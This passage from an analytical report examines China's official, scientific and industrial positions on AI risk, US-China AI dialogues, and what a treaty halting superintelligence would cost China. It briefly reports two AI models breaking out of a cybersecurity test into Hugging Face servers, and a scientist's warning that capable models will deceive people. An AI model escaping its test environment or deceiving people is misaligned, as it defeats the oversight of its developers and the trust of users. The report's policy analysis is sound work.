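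Qing Yuan's essay mentions human survival in one sentence, after discussing forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. Its proposals are modest. Qing Yuan argues that a full consensus is out of reach for now, so countries should start with "low-sensitivity" work such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. A government that wants to start with weather warnings is far from ready to admit inspectors to its data centres. The essay also supports giving industry reasonable room to experiment. It calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, which a treaty could set, but it names none. It blames export controls for the lack of trust between the great powers.

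An earlier piece on *Qiushi*'s website deals more directly with whether to stop. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) concluded that the proper response to the risk is "absolutely not" to refuse to develop and use AI. Zhong reviewed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong also cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%. If every such loss were a catastrophe, even the lower figure would be just above the 9% line in the simple game. Zhong wrote that more and more people consider the risk real, but also cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears mostly project human behaviour onto machines.

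Zhong blamed American policy, arguing that it leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. This kind of alarm is less promising for a treaty, because a government that thinks its rival is the careless one has an extra reason to develop superintelligence first, as Tan's model showed.

### The scientists

China's scientists speak more plainly than its officials. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with Senator Sanders, he said nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

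Zeng went further in an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper. He argued that the usual way of instilling human values in a model, through feedback from people, will probably fail with a superintelligence. He wanted an efficient international body with the power to act, and said it was better to slow down slightly and build firm foundations for safety than to rush. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran an English version without the "slightly" (稍稍), under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Zeng placed a special duty on developed countries with advanced technology, and his interviewer complained that some of them were pushing ahead at full speed. A Chinese reader could easily have taken this as advice for Americans.

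Still, the Party's own newspaper printed a call to slow down. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of China's public debate on AI to control rather than consent. Under such control, the interview is good evidence that the authorities tolerate Zeng's opinion, but much weaker evidence that they share it.

MIRI also cites the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the public policy scholar Xue Lan. Yao warned in 2025 that large models will deceive people once the models are intelligent enough, and he spoke of existential risks. MIRI says Xue has also expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes him only on international agreements, which he considers fragmented and less effective than they should be.

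All three men help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in February 2025, which MIRI calls China's own AI safety institute. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit prominent experts with its creation and say it faces substantial challenges at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a coalition of existing laboratories and institutes with limited resources. With a coalition, the government could raise the standing of several organisations without choosing among them. American officials could talk to knowledgeable people at CnAISDA, but those people could not commit China to anything.

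Their colleague Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University sees opinion shifting beyond academia. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) ("China and the US should advance AI safety together"), she writes that the two countries have begun to converge on the importance of AI safety. She mentions that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers, have recently talked in public about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety testing. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that such systems could escape control but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority, because it thinks a loss of control is unlikely in the near term.

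### Safe from what, and under whose control?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, including the security of the regime. English-speaking researchers usually distinguish safety, which concerns what an AI system itself might do, from security against spies, hackers and hostile states.

The official English translation of Xi's speech renders *anquan* as "security", "secure", "safe" and "safety and security" in different places. In one sentence, it also makes Xi sound slightly more cautious than he does in Chinese. He said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, but the translation reads that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

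"Control" can also mean several things. According to Arcesati, Chinese policymakers who call AI "controllable" (可控) may mean political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that for years, when senior leaders spoke of "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI, the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems.

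Losing control of AI could mean that a model ignores its operators, which is a problem for both MIRI and the Party, or that AI-made rumours spread faster than censors can delete them, which is a problem only for the Party. TC260 and Qing Yuan are clearly writing about the behaviour of models. Xi's meaning is less clear. Arcesati thinks he probably meant AI systems going wrong. She sees a possible clue in his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since "inherent" may refer to flaws in the models themselves. But she finds no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment, the question of whether an AI system's goals match those its makers intended.

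Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made his priorities clearer in September 2026, when he set out six risks of AI in a journal linked to the Cyberspace Administration. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks"), on the financial website Jinrongjie, lists them in the order he gave.

| Risk | Chen's examples |
|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread political rumours and stir up hostility |
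| Cyberattacks | American models such as Claude Mythos, which make it faster to find and exploit software flaws |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies mining Chinese data; Chinese users giving sensitive material to foreign AI products |
| Unequal technological development | Export controls, closed ecosystems and monopolies over technical standards |
| Social order | Opaque algorithms, misuse of personal data, and unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
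| Warfare | AI used for intelligence and targeting in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran |

None of Chen's six dangers is an AI system escaping its operators. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026) concludes that the Party worries above all about its hold on politics. Many of the six dangers come from people who use AI against China. A halt to larger training runs would do little to reduce these, since existing models can already produce deepfakes and find software flaws.

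Officials who think this way may also trust their ability to deal with a rogue system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a hypothetical response in which Beijing shuts the system down, blacks out the internet and rounds up the people responsible. Few governments have as much power over their companies and networks. MIRI's case for a ban rests on the claim that none of these measures would work against a superintelligence, which may be harder to accept in a country whose government has usually been able to shut down what it wants to.

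### Security agencies and industrial agencies

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), from the American think tank the Special Competitive Studies Project, tries to explain how China's leaders can both warn about AI and rush ahead with it. Channing Lee argues that the American debate sets safety against speed and concentrates on what a model might do, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. In Lee's account, the Chinese leadership wants AI to spread quickly through the economy but fears that this will weaken the Party's command of information, data and social order.

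Lee loosely associates control with the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration, and speed with the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The latter two have to meet ambitious national targets for AI adoption. Local officials have their own reasons to build computing centres. The division is not clean, since the industry ministry also helped write rules for labelling AI-generated content, and all these bodies answer to the same Party leadership.

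Neither camp has an obvious interest in a halt. According to Lee, Chen wants stronger Party leadership, stricter rules for data and online content, better monitoring, and more Chinese technology, but not slower development. The officials and researchers who do study the dangers of the most advanced models seem to have far less authority than either camp. They include officials at the science ministry, which helped issue trial rules on ethics review, and researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has drawn "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Lee also finds little in the published doctrine of China's armed forces to suggest they would support restraint.

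Companies face similar incentives. Lee writes that the immediate threat to a Chinese developer is usually breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which can put future business at risk. Dealing with a catastrophe some years away is easier to postpone.

### Growing alarm, or a plan to manage it

None of these official texts calls for slowing, pausing or banning AI development. Zeng came closest in his interview, but he was speaking as a scientist. The title of Rao (2026) summarizes the official position: *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

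MIRI reads the statements only as a sign that Beijing sees a shared danger and would talk about it, and the record since 2021 gives that reading some support. The Carnegie Endowment dates the first hint of concern about frontier AI in Chinese policy to a set of ethical norms published that year. By the end of 2026, the president had spoken of losing control of AI, the standards committee had written about recursive self-improvement, and the Party's theory journal had raised the issue of human survival. An American negotiator could now quote that journal to explain why a treaty was needed, which would have been impossible a few years ago.

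The analysts at DigiChina, Carnegie and the Special Competitive Studies Project describe more accurately what Chinese officials want to do about the danger. Officials' warnings have become stronger, but their proposed remedies have stayed much the same: monitoring, early warning, emergency response and international rules, all alongside rapid development. A government would behave this way if it thought the risk serious but manageable. The Chinese government probably puts the risk of catastrophe well below MIRI's estimate, though nothing its leaders have said shows whether they put it above or below the 9% line in the simple game.

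The Party could come to support a treaty halting superintelligence development without sharing MIRI's reasons. Its leaders are preoccupied with political security, and a superintelligence that obeyed nobody would end their control of China. They would first have to believe that such a system was possible and close. According to jacquesthibs, Chinese AI companies increasingly expect human-level AI but have not internalized the idea of superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Both companies are pursuing the process that TC260 says demands vigilance. If the Cyberspace Administration stopped one of them, that would be better evidence than another speech that Beijing fears losing control of AI.

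## How Beijing has responded to proposals for limits

Washington has not publicly offered China a halt to AI development, so Beijing has never had to accept or refuse one. The closest thing to a test came in September 2026, when the head of an American AI company called for the industry to slow down and China's government responded within two days.

### Amodei's essay and the Chinese reply

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

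In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to curb China's AI development. He warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and called for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

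The essay came out at a bad time, a few days after the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies said Claude was among the models copied. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry.

The editors of the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, were the first to reply to Amodei's essay, on Sunday. They said it might appear to be about global AI security but was in essence a "Cold War playbook", packed with provisions to contain China. When a reporter asked about the essay on Monday, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The commerce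 ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...".

The Global Times also gathered comments from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said Amodei accepts that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation but openly wants to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who has written elsewhere that the two countries are converging on AI safety, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics research director at a Shenzhen institute, said that an AI company stops being an ordinary business once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

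### Which part did Beijing reject?

Most of these complaints concern the restrictions, or the contradiction between asking for China's help and trying to weaken China. None of the officials or researchers quoted argued that slower AI development would itself be a mistake. Guo's word "fearmongering" may refer to Amodei's warning about runaway agents, his warning about a Chinese lead, or both.

Chinese officials were responding to an essay that called for both chip restrictions, which were already American policy, and a slowdown, which Washington showed no wish to pursue. Trump played down calls for a slowdown the day after the essay appeared.

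In the simple game at a 20% risk, a state does best when both sides hold back and worst when it holds back alone. Amodei wanted American companies to slow down too. But a Chinese official who noticed that Trump opposed a slowdown and that the chip restrictions would continue could easily have read his plan as a request for China to stop while America raced. A government with the preferences in that game would reject such a deal but might still accept a halt that bound both sides.

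The episode is poor evidence about how China would treat a symmetric ban, because a government opposed to any halt would have given much the same answer. It is slight evidence that Beijing was not eager for a slowdown, since an eager government might have welcomed a slower pace while condemning the restrictions. But Chinese officials had little to gain from praising half of a hostile foreign company's plan when the American president disagreed with that half.

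MIRI's draft agreement would remove some of Beijing's grounds for complaint. The United States and China would stop at the same thresholds, each would have a veto, and members could normally buy one another's AI chips. But the United States could still block sales of chipmaking equipment, and Chinese officials could attack that clause in almost the same words they used against Amodei. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question for Americans who want both cooperation on safety and restrictions on compute is "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" An offer that answered that question would test China's intentions much better than Amodei's essay did.

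### What China proposes instead

China's official alternative is to govern AI through the United Nations. Two weeks after the exchange over Amodei, a reporter suggested to Guo that a new bilateral dialogue with Washington was closer to the American model, and asked whether China had changed its stance. Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

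China's foreign ministry set out its principles in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which called for AI to remain under human control and for testing according to the level of risk. The initiative also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a complaint about export controls. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, is more practical. Most of its thirteen points are about spreading the technology, for example by building data centres, sharing open-source models and helping poorer countries use AI. Its point on safety covers risk assessment, testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response.

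China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said these efforts aim to build consensus through dialogue and create an "open, equal, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development", according to China Daily.

Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan limits how capable a model may be, how much compute a developer may use to train it, or what research may continue. Chinese officials have not said the new organisation would set such limits. The demand for human control comes closest to a limit, but it sets no threshold, so a developer could claim to meet it while training a model of any size.

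In Chinese official usage, "governance" includes promoting AI as well as restraining it. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a long Global Times article, begins its account of China's role with a new open-source model of 2.8 trillion parameters, then covers patents, chip factories and the share of large manufacturers using AI before turning to safety testing. These topics are relevant because much of what China wants from global governance is access to the technology for itself and for developing countries, though they would look like a change of subject to a negotiator from MIRI.

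That aim is hard to reconcile with the draft agreement. Mao said AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers", but the draft would give two major powers a veto over everyone else. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. If China signed the agreement, it would have to stop nearly all AI chip sales to any of those partners that did not. The earlier draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposed a council of fifteen modelled on the UN Security Council. That draft would fit China's public position better, though it would give Beijing less power.

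Beijing has not ruled out stricter rules. Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October 2026 that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Those rules could include a cap on training runs, but Wang did not propose a cap or any other specific rule.

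### Nuclear weapons, and an agreement to talk

China and the United States have agreed on few limits on AI. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had announced any wish to give that decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them. It covers only one use of AI, and a country could keep it while building a superintelligence for any other purpose. The two presidents arranged no way to check each other's compliance.

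After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Guo announced on 19 May that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He did not name a more specific subject for the talks or announce any restriction on either country.

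A government's willingness to attend talks is weak evidence that it wants limits, because talks can be useful even to governments that don't intend to slow down. Former officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) recommended talks partly because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about America.

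The United States and China first discussed AI under this arrangement in New York on 20 September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip export controls stayed off the agenda. These controls are China's main grievance, and any negotiation over compute limits would have to address them.

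AI was also a small part of trade talks between Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American trade representative. Xinhua's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has a single sentence on AI. The commerce ministry later called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can pass on warnings and arrange meetings, but they would need help from the armed forces, intelligence agencies and AI laboratories to negotiate a halt.

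### The Washington summit

Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a permanent dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
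| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American name for the dialogue is misleading because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole, including today's chatbots. The dialogue is about AI in general, so its name does not show that the two governments are discussing the systems MIRI wants to ban. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese government kept writing "AI".

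The two statements otherwise agree, so the commitment is probably real, but it only covers exchanging views and passing on warnings. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

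Later talks could be more ambitious. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), Bessent said they might cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments. Uncontrollable agents are close to MIRI's central fear, but a plan for responding to them assumes that companies will keep building agents that might escape.

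Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. This is the nearest the dialogue has come to AI development. It could matter if both countries learned to recognise the same dangerous capabilities, since a treaty would need some shared idea of what to forbid. But developers can test a model and still release it, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.

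### Shenzhen, and two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

According to Bessent, the two leaders extended the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to all large military operations. That would be a real step, because armed forces have much more reason to automate ordinary combat than a nuclear launch. But he said no major operation should begin "without a human being involved", a loose promise that one officer approving a machine's plan might satisfy.

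The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's report, in which Xi said that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. He did not announce an agreement, and the report contains nothing about military decisions. Trump's remarks on the subject were limited to a call for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

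The omission does not prove that Bessent invented the agreement, because Xinhua's summary is short and Xi's words about human control are consistent with what Bessent described. But a government can more easily disregard a promise that only the other side has publicised. Until China confirms the agreement, the safest reading is that Xi accepted the general principle, and that Bessent's account is the only evidence he agreed to apply it to the military.

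Even in its strongest form, the agreement would not slow development. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. The financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that a Bloomberg reporter asked in October when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao Ning told him to ask the responsible department. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the two governments may regard the summit as the promised November exchange. Neither appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

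### How far the two governments have come

The appendix to MIRI's draft agreement sketches a gradual route to a halt, which makes it possible to measure the distance left.

| Step on the route | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Presidents of both countries have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, but have not jointly declared superintelligence a danger |
| Domestic tracking of chips | No joint commitment announced |
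| Secure communication channels | Both governments have agreed to one for AI incidents |
| Advance notice of large training runs | No joint commitment announced |
| Binding limits on training | No joint commitment announced |

The two countries have started on the least demanding steps. A channel for warnings does not require either of them to reveal where its chips are or what its companies plan to train. Advance notice of training runs would be the first step to require that kind of openness, so China's response to such a proposal would reveal more about its attitude to a ban than another summit statement about human control.

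The incident channel could still help bring about a halt, because each government needs to know that the other also sees the danger. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful model and Beijing warned Washington, both governments would learn of the danger at about the same time, and each would know that the other knew. An honest warning would also give Washington some reason to trust the next one.

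But a government that sent such a warning would reveal to its rival how advanced its models were and how badly its developers had controlled them, so it might keep quiet and hope to contain the problem. Clear rules on what to report would make silence harder to excuse. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), as of 17 November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

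## What China would give up and what it would keep

Neither government has yet agreed to anything that would slow its AI companies. The draft agreement would slow them, and how much China would give up depends on how much of its AI programme requires models stronger than today's.

| Part of the programme | Position under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Running existing models in factories, offices and hospitals | Allowed, with larger chip clusters in monitored data centres |
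| Training specialised models, such as those for drug discovery | Allowed, but runs above 10²² FLOP need American and Chinese approval |
| Upgrading existing models | Free up to 10²² FLOP, with approval up to 10²³, forbidden above that |
| Training new general models near the frontier | Forbidden |
| Releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Existing models stay public; new ones must fit the training limits |
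| Making AI chips | Allowed in monitored factories, perhaps under a yearly cap |
| Designing better AI chips | Restricted: inspectors would control or ban the research |
| Military AI | No separate ban; the same limits on training and chips apply |

### The AI+ plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, launched its "AI+" plan in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The council wants AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

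China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, puts the use of AI in key industries at over 80%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). That figure covers AI of any kind, while the 2027 target covers agents and devices, so it probably doesn't mean China has met the target early. The commission's next priorities are mining, work at height and disaster response. China also has more than 30 national bases where companies can try out AI before buying it.

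A halt would leave nearly all of this legal. But the targets measure adoption of agents, and the people who build Chinese agents don't think the agents are good enough yet. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that agents are limited because they can't keep learning on the job. A user has to supply all the background that a human employee would have picked up, which is almost impossible, so AI cannot replace employees, according to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?"). China could reach 90% adoption with the agents of 2026 and still get less economic benefit than it hoped for.

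### New models and upgrades

The largest outright loss is the next generation of general models. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, says Chinese companies usually train on 30 to 50 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words (Ke Yang 可杨, 2026, *智谱回应"只会后训练"质疑*, "Zhipu answers doubts that it 'can only do post-training'"). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute in FLOP by multiplying the number of tokens by six and by the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Combined with parameter counts from Zhou Li's essay *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance", 2026), this gives a rough estimate of how far China's leading models exceed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

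| Model | Parameters used per token | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 40 billion | 0.7–1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7–12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 0.9–1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9–15 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 104 billion | 1.9–3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 19–31 |

China could keep running all three, but a new model trained on 30 trillion tokens could use at most about 5.6 billion parameters per token, a seventh as many as GLM-5.3 uses.

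Upgrades matter almost as much. Zhipu finished training the base of its GLM-5 series in January 2026 and built three further versions on it, mostly through post-training, the practice and feedback a model gets after its initial training. On Zhipu's own coding tests, GLM-5.3's completion rate for whole tasks was more than 50% higher than its predecessor's. Under the draft, Zhipu could give GLM-5.3 a further training run of at most about 400 billion tokens, using only methods on the inspectors' approved list. Chinese negotiators would surely ask whether several such runs in a row would count as one, because Article IV does not specify.

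A ban would affect software companies more than mines or steelworks. China's industry ministry wants better coding tools and development platforms by 2028, according to People's Daily's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026), and new models have been improving quickly at coding.

A ban would restrict some scientific uses of AI but not others. Researchers could still train specialised models and use general ones such as Kimi K3. Moonshot says K3 took two hours to do research programming that would take an experienced scientist a week or two. Moonshot has also shown K3 designing and testing a chip by itself, according to Zhang Xiaohui (张晓慧, 2026), in *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途* ("From catching up to 'touching high'"). If that were an AI chip, the work would be illegal even though K3 itself would be allowed.

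### Customers abroad

Chinese developers have won foreign users by publishing their models' weights and charging little to run them. By March 2026, Zhipu had more than four million registered users and companies and served 218 countries and regions. In June, an executive said Moonshot's paying users abroad and its revenue from selling access to its models had each grown by 400%, according to *国产大模型Kimi表态* ("Kimi states its position") (Kuaikeji 快科技, 2026).

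A halt would not recall the Chinese models already released, and it would stop American companies from releasing better ones. Zhou writes that the leading Chinese models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American models, in some cases less than a tenth. If nobody could compete on capability, price would matter more, and Liang expects China to make the cheapest AI, as it already does with many other goods.

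The companies themselves might do less well. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so a developer with nothing newer to sell would have to compete with every data centre that had downloaded its last release. Liang says DeepSeek's prices are already too low for outside hosts to make a profit, but high enough for DeepSeek to recover its hardware costs in ten months. A less efficient company couldn't count on undercutting those hosts and still recovering its costs.

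### Chips

China's industry ministry counted 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* report of August 2026. If the ministry uses the same number format as the draft agreement, that equals the capacity of about 2.2 million H100s. The agreement would require China to register nearly all of it.

Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips. Zhipu runs its models on the order of 100,000 of them. According to the transcript in Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting"), Liang said the main remaining bottleneck for domestic chips is how many the factories can make. A halt would let monitored factories make more chips unless the Council capped world output, and China could veto a cap.

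But Article VIII restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Huawei would be stuck making roughly the chips it makes now, while its Chinese customers would become free to buy Nvidia's. That would clearly benefit companies that only want to run models, but Article VIII may be the hardest clause in the agreement for the Chinese government to accept, because it has spent years trying to do without American chips.

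### The army

In 2017 Xi told the Party congress that the armed forces should speed up "intelligentization" (智能化), the use of AI in weapons, intelligence and command. The 2022 congress confirmed the goal. The draft agreement does not forbid intelligentization. The army could keep using existing models to sort intelligence or plan operations, and it could train small ones freely. A run of 10²² FLOP can train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens, which is more than most drones would need to recognise a vehicle.

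Larger military models are a problem because Article IV would require an American inspector to see the People's Liberation Army's code and data before any run above 10²² FLOP. Article VII promises lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors, but Article IV contains no such exception. Neither the People's Liberation Army nor the Pentagon seems likely to accept this kind of inspection by the other country. Both militaries would probably stay below 10²² FLOP or ask for an exemption.

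The draft defines AI chips broadly, so its restrictions on chip design would also apply to processors in drones and missiles. American forces would face the same limits, so a Chinese general's objection would depend on whether he expected China's military position relative to the United States to improve or worsen without the limits.

### One factory under a halt

AI is already in use at every stage of Chinese manufacturing, from design to maintenance, according to the industry ministry. An imaginary car-parts factory spends 70 million yuan a year on four kinds of work. The savings below are also invented, and apply once the factory has finished installing each system.

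| Work | Yearly cost (million yuan) | Saving with 2026 models | Saving with the models it hopes for by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting parts | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Repairs and stoppages | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Planning, purchasing and paperwork | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Assembly | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 70 | 12 | 23 |

The agreement would hardly change the factory's daily routine. The factory could keep a server with eight H100s on site and rent anything bigger from a monitored data centre. It could train GLM-5.3 on its own manuals and fault records without asking permission, because the training would need about 40 billion tokens to reach the 10²² threshold.

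Suppose a Chinese organization was saving 4 million yuan a year with AI when China signed. Under the halt, it could still reach 12 million a year by installing existing models. Without the halt, it could reach 23 million, so the agreement would cost it 11 million of the 19 million yuan in further annual savings it had hoped for, or 58%. If new models disappointed and savings without the halt reached only 15 million, the loss would be 3 million of 11 million, or 27%.

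The share also depends on how much the factory has left to install. If it had already reached 12 million, any further gains would have to come from better models. The commission's figure of 80% therefore weakens the claim that little would be lost in a halt, unless many of those companies have barely started using the AI they have.

Assembly is the uncertain case. The draft permits robotics for specific tasks, so a robot trained to fit one kind of door would be legal, but a general model that let a robot learn any job in the factory might count as progress towards superintelligence. The distinction would matter a good deal, because Chongqing, one of China's largest cities, has made robots and other "embodied" AI a priority in its five-year plan.

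The official adoption figures don't show how much growth comes from AI across the whole economy. Zhang reports that Beijing's AI industry was worth 450 billion yuan in 2025, half the national total. That puts the national industry at about 900 billion yuan, roughly 0.6% of a GDP of 140 trillion, or less if the figure counts sales rather than value added. Most of what China hopes to gain must therefore come from higher productivity in other industries. As with the factory, the question is how much of that gain can still come from installing today's models.

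Liang told investors that he expects demand from businesses to grow fast but thinks it is limited with the present generation of AI. He also said that if technology froze where it was, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its models, and that this would be enough (Li Lei and Wen Menghua [李蕾 and 温梦华], 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ["What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in his 3-hour-44-minute closed meeting?"]). He was reassuring people about their money, but few executives have said as plainly that their company could survive a halt.

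### A tool, or a race to general AI?

Analysts disagree about how much China would lose mainly because they disagree about what it wants from AI. Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson in September 2026 that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, and that AI+ is the country's biggest AI policy of recent years. He said that China's leaders, unlike participants in American debates, don't treat every advance as a sign of how close AGI is. If he is right, China would still get most of what it wants from AI under a halt to superintelligence development.

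The government's recent plans support him. At a November press conference on their aims for 2026 to 2030, planning commission officials talked about expanding AI across industries to create new sources of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

The laboratories have been saying something different, and saying it more openly over the course of 2026. In May, Liang told investors that DeepSeek works only on the main line towards AGI and regards its products as by-products. He said step-by-step reasoning in 2025 and agents in 2026 would be followed by models that keep learning, and then by models that develop their own successors. He also said the next model's first purpose was to help DeepSeek's own staff, because that was the fastest way to AGI. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcripts that leaked in July, but Li and Wen report that an institutional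 investor in the company vouched for their contents.

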